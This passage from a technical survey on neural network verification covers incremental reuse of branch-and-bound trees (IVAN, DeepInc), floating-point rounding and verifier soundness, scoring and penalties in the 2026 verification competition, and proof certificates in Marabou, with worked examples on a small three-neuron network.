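Developers often change a network after verifying it. They may round its weights to fewer bits (quantisation) or retrain it briefly to fix a mistake. The old proof doesn't cover the new network, and a new search from scratch may take as long as the first. But the verifier can reuse the splits, because Lemma 1 doesn't depend on the weights. A tree built for one network is a valid decomposition for every network with the same ReLUs.

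### Old splits, new results

Suppose retraining changes the output of the three-neuron network from 2·h2 − h1 + h3 to 2.1·h2 − 0.9·h1 + h3. The property is still o ≥ 0.8 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound on the new output of 2.1·max(0, −x) + 0.55·(x + 1), whose minimum is 0.55, at x = 0. This is below 0.8, so a verifier that starts from scratch cannot prove the property at the root and splits h1.

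| Problem | Inputs | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| h1 active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |

That takes three analyser calls. A verifier that starts from the two old leaves skips the root and needs only two.

The analyser has to check every leaf again on the new weights, with newly computed pre-activation ranges, because the old results may no longer hold. If retraining had changed the coefficient of h1 from −1 to −1.3 and left the others unchanged, the output in the active leaf would be 1 − 0.3x, which falls to 0.7 at x = 1. The two leaves would still cover the interval, but the old Verified result for the active leaf would be wrong, and a program that copied it would be unsound.

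An old tree can also be larger than the new network needs. If the coefficient of h1 is −0.3, the bound at the root is 0.85, so one call at the root proves the property, while starting from the two leaves takes two calls.

Ugare and colleagues derive a formula for the number of calls. Written in terms of leaves, it gives 2L − L₀ calls for a search that starts with L₀ leaves and ends with L, all verified, with one call for each starting leaf and two for each new split. A search from scratch starts with one leaf, so it makes 2L − 1 calls. If the old tree is exactly what the new network needs, the search makes L calls, so plain reuse saves slightly less than half. To save more, the verifier has to finish with fewer leaves.

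### Reordering and pruning

Their tool, IVAN, tries to do this by learning which splits helped the first time. The observed improvement of a split is the increase in the lower bound from the parent to whichever child improved less. IVAN averages this over all the nodes where the verifier split a given ReLU r, which gives a score H_obs(r). For the new network, it chooses splits by

α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ),

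where H is the score from the usual branching heuristic, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and θ is the improvement that counts as worthwhile.

Reordering conflicts with reuse, since the old tree contains its splits in the old order. IVAN therefore prunes the tree first. If a split improved the bound by no more than θ, IVAN removes it and keeps only one of the two subtrees below it. It keeps the subtree of the child whose bound improved less, because that child more closely resembles the parent and its later splits are more likely to suit the parent too.

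Suppose the verifier for the original three-neuron network had split h2 first, and its linear program kept the original triangles for unsplit neurons. The bound stays at 0.5 in both halves, so the improvement is 0. The verifier then splits h1 in each half, which raises the bound to 1. The tree has seven nodes and four leaves. IVAN removes the split on h2 and can keep either half, because both improved equally. Suppose it keeps the half where h2 is active. The pruned tree then splits only h1. Verifying the retrained network takes seven calls from scratch with the same order of splits, four with plain reuse, and two with the pruned tree.

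IVAN can safely discard the other half, whose leaves covered every positive x, because it also drops the assumption "h2 active" from the half it keeps. The leaf "h2 active and h1 active", which contained only x = 0, becomes "h1 active" and now contains every x from 0 to 1. A program that discarded the other half but kept the assumption would leave all positive inputs unchecked.

The same argument works for any tree. After pruning, every node still has zero or two children, and the two edges below a node still carry opposite phases of one ReLU. The pruned tree is therefore a specification tree, and Lemma 1 applies. Pruning adds no splits to any path, so the search still ends. The earlier soundness and completeness results therefore cover pruned trees too. The remaining leaves may contain more inputs than before, so the analyser would have to check them again even if the weights had not changed.

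In Ugare and colleagues' worked example, verification takes nine calls from scratch, five with reuse alone, five with reordering alone and three with the pruned tree.

### How much the last layer can change

Theorem 4 of Ugare and colleagues gives a condition under which plain reuse needs no further splits. It covers only changes to the weights of the last layer. Write the property as C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C a list of coefficients, and define:

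- m, the smallest lower bound on C·Y that the analyser finds at any leaf
- η, the greatest length of any list of last-hidden-layer values that the analyser allows at any leaf (length here means the square root of the sum of squares)
- ‖E‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes

If ‖E‖ ≤ |m| / (‖C‖·η), the tree proves the property for the new network exactly when it proves it for the old one.

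When no ReLU follows the last layer, the important direction has a short proof. If the hidden values are h, the outputs change by E·h, whose length is at most ‖E‖·η. C·Y therefore changes by at most ‖C‖·‖E‖·η, which is no more than m, so a bound that was at least 0 stays at least 0. (The other direction needs a strict inequality. If the change exactly equals the limit, a negative bound can rise to 0, which is enough to prove the property.)

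Subtracting 0.8 from the output of the three-neuron network puts the property in the required form with C = 1. Both leaves then have a bound of 1 − 0.8, so m = 0.2. The vector of hidden values with the largest norm is (1, 0, 2), at x = 1, so η = √5, about 2.24. The limit on ‖E‖ is therefore 0.2/2.24, or about 0.089. Changing two weights by 0.05 each gives ‖E‖ ≈ 0.071, so the theorem guarantees that the old leaves suffice. The retraining above changed two weights by 0.1 each, giving ‖E‖ ≈ 0.141. The old leaves still sufficed even though this exceeds the limit, so staying under the limit is sufficient but not necessary.

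A change in an earlier layer also alters the hidden values, the ranges and the relaxations. Ugare and colleagues left a bound for that case to future work. Quantisation usually changes every layer, so the theorem doesn't explain their experimental results.

### IVAN's results in 2023

Ugare and colleagues quantised networks to 16 and 8 bits and verified the same properties before and after. Five of the networks, with 512 to 9,508 neurons, classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. For these, the baseline ran branch and bound from scratch, with ReLU splitting and linear programs based on the triangle relaxation. The table shows the baseline's total time divided by that of each version of IVAN, over the properties that the baseline solved within the time limit.

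| Network | Bits | Reuse only | Reordering only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| Digits, fully connected | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| Digits, convolutional | 8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
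| Photographs, wide | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Photographs, wide | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deep | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| Photographs, deep | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these classifiers. The ten totals in the last column have a geometric mean of about 2.2, so they presumably calculated their figure differently. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16 does, and it gives smaller speedups for all five networks.

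On the wide network at 8 bits, plain reuse was slower than starting again, with a ratio of 0.75. This could happen if the old tree is too large or badly chosen for the new weights, because reuse must check every leaf. The highest ratio for plain reuse, 2.51, is above the limit of 2 that follows from counting calls. That limit assumes that every call takes equally long and that a fresh search would rebuild the same tree, so at least one of these assumptions must have been false.

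IVAN's largest speedup was 43 times, in a case where the baseline needed 75.54 seconds and a tree of 345 nodes, and IVAN needed 1.73 seconds and 14 analyser calls. Most cases gained little. On the same network, 83 properties had speedups below 1.2 times, but IVAN verified them all in 16.27 seconds, so the few hard properties had more effect on the total running time.

On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the geometric mean speedup was 3.8 over RefineZono, a baseline that splits the input region. Input splits are even easier to reuse than ReLU splits, because the boxes stay the same when the weights change.

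Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. IVAN was faster than the baseline on all five classifiers with changes of 2%, but slower on four of them with changes of 10%, because the old tree no longer suited the network. They did not compare IVAN with verifiers that bound many leaves at once on a graphics processor, so the speedups don't show how it would have ranked against the fastest tools.

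Two later tools change the order in which the verifier visits the old tree. *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (Tang, 2024) describes I-IVAN, which first checks the subproblems where the old network violated the property. I-IVAN also reuses information from the old bound computations, and was up to 7.71 times faster than IVAN. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which ranks old nodes by depth and bounds, much as Oliva does for a single network. On 1,445 problems, Olive did clearly better than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as well when the property held.

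### Carrying over the reason a leaf closed

DeepInc, the solver by Yang and colleagues, keeps the tree and part of the old proof. The simplex method inside Reluplex rewrites the network's linear equations to express certain variables, called basic variables, as weighted sums of the others. A leaf closes when the bounds on the variables make one of these equations impossible to satisfy. For every closed leaf, DeepInc stores the assumptions on its path, the set of basic variables and the impossible equation.

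In the active leaf of the original three-neuron network, the equation is o = 1, which contradicts the o < 0.8 that a violation requires. On the retrained network, the same rewriting gives o = 1 + 0.1x. Since x is between 0 and 1 there, o is at least 1 and the contradiction remains. With the coefficient of −1.3, the equation is o = 1 − 0.3x, which allows o = 0.7. The contradiction no longer holds, so DeepInc runs a new Reluplex search on that leaf.

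The stored equation therefore only suggests where to look for a proof. It is valid for the new network if the contradiction still follows after DeepInc recomputes the equations and bounds from the new weights. The network must also keep the same structure, so that each old neuron corresponds to a new one.

If the old search found a counterexample, DeepInc starts with the leaf that contained it. It then tries the leaves that the old search never reached, beginning with those whose assumptions differ least from the first leaf's, and tries the closed leaves last.

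Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five collision-avoidance networks, changing weights by up to 5%. It was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases, and Marabou took about twice as long in total. When they changed all the weights, 86% to 89% of the old closed leaves closed again without a new search. They had found that restoring the old basic variables seldom helped, so the version they tested skipped that step. The gains therefore came mostly from reusing the old tree and tightening bounds rather than from the stored equations.

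### Clauses from a smaller network

IVAN and DeepInc both require the neurons to stay the same. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) introduced residual reasoning, which works when the neurons change in one particular way. The verifier first merges neurons to make a smaller, abstract network whose output is never lower than the original's. Suppose a violation is an output above c. If the abstract network has no violation, neither does the original. If the abstract network has only a spurious counterexample, the verifier undoes one merge and tries again on the refined network.

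Suppose the abstract network has a merged neuron v, and raising v raises the output. Refinement splits v into v₁ and v₂. If the verifier proves that no violation exists with v active, it can record a clause for the refined network that rules out violations with both v₁ and v₂ active. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, so any input that activates both v₁ and v₂ also activates v. The abstract network's output on that input is at least as high as the refined network's, so a violation in the refined network would also be one in the abstract network, where the verifier has ruled it out. If lowering v raises the output instead, and the verifier proves that no violation exists with v inactive, it can record that at least one of v₁ and v₂ is active in any violation.

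Because the proof for v may have depended on other splits, the verifier may use a clause only under a guard condition with two parts:

- The splits on earlier layers, on the other neurons in the same layer, and on v and its two parts must match in the two searches.
- In later layers, the verifier must have split every neuron. Those that raise the output when they rise must be active, and those that raise it when they fall must be inactive.

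The second part is restrictive because a clause about an early layer can't prune anything until the search has fixed every neuron in all later layers. On 1,080 collision-avoidance queries with a two-hour limit, residual reasoning still reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. Bookkeeping took about 82 of the average 885 seconds per query.

### Conflicts learned on a fixed network

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse the clauses that Marabou learns when it closes leaves, but keep the network fixed and change the query. A clause remains valid for a later query if three conditions hold:

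- The network is exactly the same.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- The new set of bad outputs lies inside the old one.

Under these conditions, every violation of the new property also violates the old one, so the old clause can't exclude any violation of the new property. In the original three-neuron network, for example, the proof of o ≥ 0.8 yields the clause "h1 is not active in any violation". This clause is still valid for o ≥ 0.7, because any output below 0.7 is also below 0.8.

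The clause may be false after a weight change. With the coefficient of −1.3, x = 1 makes h1 active and gives an output of 0.7, so the clause would rule out a real counterexample to o ≥ 0.8. IVAN would find it when it rechecked the active leaf.

De Palma and colleagues also keep the network fixed and vary the input region, but they reuse only the leaves of the old tree. Since they check each leaf again, the new region doesn't have to lie inside the old one.

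Learned conflicts can speed up the search for how far an image can be perturbed before the network's classification changes. The verifier runs a binary search over the perturbation size ε, and each query can reuse conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. On 1,000 handwritten digits, Elsaleh and colleagues reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and solved 185 cases instead of 160. The speedup was 1.92 when Marabou repeatedly split the input region of a hard query into smaller boxes, because each box lies inside its parent and can reuse all of the parent's conflicts.

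## Rounding errors and the soundness of verifiers as programs

The soundness theorems are about real numbers, but verifiers and networks are programs that round most of their results. Rounding can lead to a false Verified in three ways:

- The analyser's own rounding can push a lower bound above the true minimum.
- A solver can accept a leaf because its conditions for a proof nearly hold.
- The verifier can correctly prove the property for the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed program computes slightly different outputs.

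### How computers round

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of 2. Single precision (32 bits) has 24 significant digits and double precision (64 bits) has 53. Above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), single precision skips the odd numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again after rounding.

Szász and colleagues use the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to show that floating-point results depend on precision. Calculated from left to right, it is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

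### Rounding bounds outward

An analyser can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. Suppose retraining changes the three-neuron network's output to 2·h2 − 1.2004·h1 + h3. In the leaf where h1 is active, the output is 1 − 0.2004x, which falls to 0.7996 at x = 1, so the property o ≥ 0.8 is false. A program that rounds this minimum to the nearest thousandth gets 0.800 and wrongly returns Verified, but if it rounds down, it gets 0.799 and does not return Verified.

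Outward rounding is sound because the interval still contains the exact result after each step. If one number lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d], their exact sum lies between a + c and b + d. Rounding a + c down and b + d up can only widen the interval, so it still contains the exact sum. The same reasoning works for multiplication by a weight and for the ReLU. For sums, Szász and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the exact result whatever order the analyser adds the terms in.

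Widening the intervals to cover rounding errors makes the verifier incomplete. Wider intervals give weaker bounds, so an analyser that was exact at the leaves in real arithmetic no longer is. If a property holds by a margin smaller than the accumulated rounding error, the verifier can run out of splits and have to return Unknown.

Not every tool rounds outward in every mode. In their 2026 competition entry, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on CPUs, although PyRAT can also use GPUs for larger networks.

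### Solver tolerances

Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers also work in floating point, and they accept constraint violations smaller than a set tolerance. This is harmless if it only lets in extra points, because the solver then behaves like a slightly looser relaxation, and the verifier can detect a spurious counterexample by running the network on it.

A solver that overstates the minimum can make the verifier unsound. Suppose the output falls by 10⁻⁷ for each unit that some variable increases, and the solver treats this slope as 0. If the variable can increase by a million, the true minimum may be 0.1 below the reported one. A leaf with a reported minimum of 0.85 could then have a true minimum of 0.75, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that o ≥ 0.8.

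Mixed-integer solvers add another risk, because they usually stop once the best solution found and the proven lower bound are close enough. If these are 0.8001 and 0.7999, a program that takes 0.8001 as the minimum also returns Verified without a proof.

Szász and colleagues note that solver heuristics can break soundness. They retested a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in solvers. The attack worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation, but not against DeepPoly, DeepZ or the 64-bit version of β-CROWN. The risk is still relevant because six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition listed a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver, as required or optional.

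A verifier can use a linear-programming solver without trusting its arithmetic. Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid lower bound for a leaf, so the verifier can take the solver's approximate multipliers and recompute the bound itself with outward rounding. Solver errors then make the bound weaker but not false. For example, in the leaf where the output is 1 − x and the split condition is x ≤ 0, the best multiplier is 1. If the solver returns 0.9999, the recomputed bound is about 0.9999, still far above 0.8. This method is harder to use with a mixed-integer solver, which closes many leaves internally and would have to supply multipliers for each.

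### The deployed network is a different function

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds hold for the program in use. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

For example, an analyser that sums 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in single precision by first cancelling the two large numbers gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum. But a deployed program that starts with 2²⁴ + 1 outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the analyser adds in the same order as the program, it gets [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum and the program's output.

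Interval arithmetic is therefore practically sound if it copies the program's order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the analyser has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce them. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard, because a closely related problem is. Their negative results extend to DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes, which all reduce to a form of interval arithmetic when the network only adds constants.

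The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. On parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it would still analyse the mathematical function. Szász and colleagues found that all the verifiers they tested could be made to give wrong results about deployed networks.

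The mismatch can also make a verifier reject a property that the deployed network satisfies. The network receives only inputs that the computer can represent, and a counterexample in exact arithmetic may not be one of them.

Rounding can also change how common activation functions behave. In real arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the single-precision version does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286. The numerator grows by 2.86 millionths, but rounding makes the denominator grow by 3.81 millionths, so the quotient falls. A correct proof that SoftSign is monotonic in real arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee that the program is monotonic.

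### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Measuring the effect of a network's rounding alone requires a verifier that makes no rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a robustness certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Without splitting anything, the certifier computes a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin between two scores by at most L·d. If the margin at x exceeds L·ε for every competing label, no input within ε of x can get a different label. L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, but this slack doesn't absorb rounding errors at very small distances, because L·ε shrinks with ε and rounding errors don't.

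Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers in single precision, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, ε was larger, from about 0.0004 to 0.009. Researchers normally use values of ε from 0.141 to 0.3 for these classifiers, and a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at those values.

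The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights:

| Images | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small colour photographs | 370 | 7.9% |

These are lower bounds, since the search can miss counterexamples. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so a user would probably not notice the change from accuracy alone. Rounding seems unlikely to invalidate many useful certificates for networks trained in good faith, but a verifier that uses real arithmetic can't distinguish them from the altered ones.

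### Certifying the floating-point network

Murray fixes this by bounding the rounding error separately. Suppose rounding changes the margin by at most D at every input within ε of x. The computed margin at another such input x′ can then be lower than the computed margin at x by at most L·ε + 2D, with one D for the error at each input. The certificate is therefore valid if the computed margin at x is larger than L·ε + 2D. If L·ε = 0.45 and the computed margin is 0.5, the certificate is valid for D = 0.02 but not for D = 0.03.

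The bound on rounding comes from a standard model of floating-point error, in which each operation has a relative error of at most u. In single precision, u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. (Results very close to 0 need an extra absolute term, and the program must not overflow.) Under this model, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values. For 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, this is about 4, so the computed sum must lie roughly between −3 and 5. That range is wide, but it contains both 0 and 1, the results that different orders of addition give.

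A network is risky when large terms in its sums cancel each other. The error in the formula grows with the absolute values of the terms, so it can then be much bigger than the result. For a weighted sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0006.

Murray's method covers networks of fully connected layers whose activation functions cause no rounding, such as ReLU and absolute value, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray applied it to all 500,000 test cases of one dataset. Accounting for rounding reduced the number of certificates only slightly, except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements of the network in double precision recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program is a separate Python implementation without such a proof.

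The method is fast because it uses a single constant for the whole network, but this also limits what it can prove. It is incomplete and has no splitting step for cases where the constant is too loose.

Murray also compared it with ERAN, a toolbox that accounts for the network's rounding within bound propagation. In single precision, ERAN's GPUPoly allowed so much for rounding that it lost most of its certificates on most of the models. It was also more than ten times slower. Murray calls ERAN sound for floating-point execution, yet Szász and colleagues misled verifiers including two of ERAN's methods, DeepPoly and DeepZ. This is probably because a method can allow for rounding in one order of operations without covering every order that a deployed program might use.

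*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, which Murray cites, has the same goal but uses mixed-integer programs. In principle, such a program can account for rounding errors by letting each computed pre-activation differ from its exact value by up to a proven error bound. The solver's own tolerances are a separate problem, and the search can take exponential time.

### Verifying the code itself

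A more direct approach is to verify the network's source code with tools made for ordinary software. These tools follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic, so in principle they analyse the program that runs. They need more detail than a standard network file contains, including the order of operations and the code for functions such as tanh, which differs between mathematical libraries.

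Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They established every correct answer in advance, using methods such as building a program to have a known answer or testing every input. On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

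The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference. Performance has improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, and the annual software verification competition has included the new version since 2026. But modelling the arithmetic exactly still restricts verification to networks far smaller than branch and bound can handle.

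### How the 2026 competition judges counterexamples

Rounding also makes it difficult to decide which one is right when two verifiers disagree. The competition's organisers need a precise rule for this, because a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10.

Ladner and colleagues say they dropped the earlier tolerance on inputs because it changes the problem. For example, the original three-neuron network satisfies o ≤ 2 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. With an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a tool could submit x = −1.0001 as a counterexample, since the output there is 2.0002. It would then have refuted a different property from the one another tool had proved.

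The new rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The organisers ignore any output that the tool reports and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. They then classify the result:

| Input | Output from the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies φ exactly | violates ψ exactly | 10 points, and any tool that answered Verified is wrong |
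| satisfies φ exactly | violates ψ only within 10⁻⁴ | 10 points, but no penalty for tools that answered Verified |
| breaks φ | any | invalid |

The tolerance on outputs protects tools that find a real violation close to the threshold, where a different order of operations could change the reference result. It also means that contradictory answers can both earn points. In the example, x = −1 lies in the region and gives an output of exactly 2. This satisfies o ≤ 2 but is within 10⁻⁴ of violating it, so a tool that submitted x = −1 would score 10 points for refuting a true property. The organisers acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. Their reference run makes borderline decisions reproducible, but these decisions still depend on the software because the reference run also rounds.

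### Incorrect answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. The penalty totals include wrong answers and claimed violations that had no valid counterexample, so they do not show how many proofs were false.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classification (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
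| nnenum | 58 | sentence classification (54), malware (2), aircraft collision avoidance (1), control systems (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate got no credit for violations on any benchmark. Its total therefore has little to do with rounding. Programming mistakes like this one can outnumber subtle numerical errors.

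The penalties affected the ranking. On sentence classification, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 points for the other 86, so its score for that benchmark was 0. If it had returned Unknown in those cases, its overall score would have been about 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6, and it would have taken third place.

Theoretical soundness was a poor predictor of which tools were penalised. SobolBox, whose Verified answers are based on sampling rather than proof, received two penalties, while SuperSimple, which uses a sound method, received 14. Vibecheck, which was written mostly by an AI model, gave 3,108 correct answers and received no penalties. PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright also received none.

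A lack of penalties is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, however, because a false Verified can be penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample. ACT returned Verified for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, returned it for 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most queries with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, but the scoring can't show whether its result reflects a better method or an error.

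### Benchmarks with known answers

The remedy is to build queries whose answers are known in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. One output of each network is 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and a violation requires this output to be at most 0. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points, and a bound that is even slightly too high can exclude them. This may explain some of SuperSimple's penalties.

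Those networks are artificial. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a way to train networks that contain known counterexamples but otherwise behave normally. Most verifiers run a quick attack before they start the proof, so a counterexample that the attack finds would not test the proof. The networks are therefore trained to give wrong answers at chosen points but to be correct and robust on most other inputs, so that an attack has little to guide it towards those points. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, covering several architectures and the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activation functions. Its creators can keep the locations of the counterexamples secret from tool developers.

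Every query in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample, so any Verified answer probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. But a developer who knew this could program a tool never to return Verified on that benchmark. The 2026 version also included queries without counterexamples. Of its 60 queries, the tools found counterexamples for 45, proved 14 and left one unresolved.

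All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties there were on queries with a confirmed counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, settled all 59 resolved queries correctly and received its only penalty on the one unresolved query. Since no tool had a valid counterexample for that query, a Verified answer would not have been penalized, so α,β-CROWN presumably submitted a counterexample that failed the check. The penalty put it behind vibecheck, which settled only 53 queries but made no mistakes.

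## Proof certificates and verified verifier code

Comparing tools exposes a false Verified result only when one of them finds a counterexample. A verifier can justify its answer by writing out its proof as a certificate, which a separate and much simpler program checks. Alternatively, people can prove that the verifier's code is correct.

### What a certificate contains

The certificate is the specification tree with a short proof for every leaf. The checker confirms that the splits cover the region and that no leaf contains a violation. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs, which are the complicated parts of a verifier's work.

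The three-neuron network from the first section has output o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property to verify is o ≥ 0.8. In the leaf where h1 = ReLU(x) is inactive, x ≤ 0 and the output is 1 − x. A violation there requires 1 − x < 0.8, or equivalently x − 0.2 > 0. The split condition is −x ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives −0.2 > 0, which is false, so the leaf contains no violation.

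This short proof takes the formula 1 − x for granted. A checker should start from the network itself:

| Fact about a violation in this leaf | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o − 2·h2 + h1 − h3 = 0 | output layer | 1 |
| h2 + x ≥ 0 | a ReLU is never below its pre-activation | 2 |
| h3 − x − 1 ≥ 0 | the same, for h3 | 1 |
| −h1 ≥ 0 | h1 is inactive | 1 |
| −x ≥ 0 | h1 is inactive | 1 |
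| 0.8 − o ≥ 0 | the output violates the property | 1 |

Multiplying each left-hand side by its multiplier and adding the results cancels all the variables and leaves −0.2. A sum of terms that are each 0 or more cannot be negative, so the six facts cannot all be true. The proof for this leaf is just the list of multipliers. An equation may have a multiplier of either sign, but an inequality needs one that is at least 0, since a negative multiplier would reverse it.

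By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear equations and non-strict inequalities has no solution exactly when some list of multipliers produces a contradiction like this. The table shows the easy direction, that a contradiction rules out a solution, and a checker's soundness depends only on this direction. The other direction guarantees that every impossible leaf has a certificate once its conditions are linear.

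The multiplier of 1 for the condition −x ≥ 0 is also the best value of β for this leaf in β-CROWN. So, in principle, a verifier based on bound propagation already computes much of what a certificate needs.

The table encodes a violation as o ≤ 0.8, although o = 0.8 satisfies the property. This makes no difference here, but it would for the property o ≥ 1, which holds with no margin. The input x = 0 gives o = 1, which satisfies the non-strict condition o ≤ 1, so no certificate exists. A certificate would exist in a format that allowed the strict condition o < 1, because the inequalities would then sum to the contradiction 0 > 0.

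### How Marabou produces certificates

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* added certificates to Marabou. The simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another. For each equation it derives, Marabou records the multiple of each original equation that went into it. If a derived equation cannot hold within the variables' bounds, these multiples, one number for each original equation, are the proof for the leaf.

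Marabou tightens bounds thousands of times during a search, and many of these bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Instead of storing a proof for each one, Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. It updates these lists so that they always refer to the bounds set by the query and the splits. The memory they need depends on the number of variables and equations, not on how often the bounds change.

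Some conclusions don't follow from linear facts alone. In the active leaf of the example, the pre-activation of h2 is at most 0, so h2 must be 0 because it is the output of a ReLU. Marabou stores such steps as lemmas. *PICID* (2025) describes a lemma as a causing bound (here −x ≤ 0) from which the verifier infers a derived bound (h2 ≤ 0). The certificate contains multipliers that prove the causing bound and identifies the rule that Marabou applied. This rule must be on a list agreed in advance. The derived bound is valid only at the node where Marabou learned it and at the nodes below it.

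The checker first compares the query with the root of the tree. It then visits every node, confirms that each split uses the phases of one ReLU in the query, checks the lemmas, and adds up the facts at each leaf. None of this requires division, which makes the arithmetic more stable.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports a test of Marabou on 180 aircraft collision-avoidance queries. Marabou returned Verified for 113 of them, with certificates that had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, spread over 16 queries. A rejection means that the leaf's proof is wrong, not that the property is false. The researchers passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved in under 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a violation. All 113 Verified answers were therefore correct.

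Producing the certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. Checking them took less time than solving the queries, "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took either about a third or about two thirds as long as solving.

### Size and unsupported features

The proof for one leaf is short, but a tree can have many leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that the number of splits, and so the proof size, can be exponential in the number of neurons. The collision-avoidance certificates averaged about 13,000 leaves. With at least 305 equations per network and 8 bytes per number, storing the multipliers alone in full would take roughly 30 megabytes per query. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* calls such proofs "extremely large" and says that this limits their use.

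The method also doesn't cover all of Marabou's features. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers turned off the bound-propagation methods that could not yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still restricts proof production to a subset of features.

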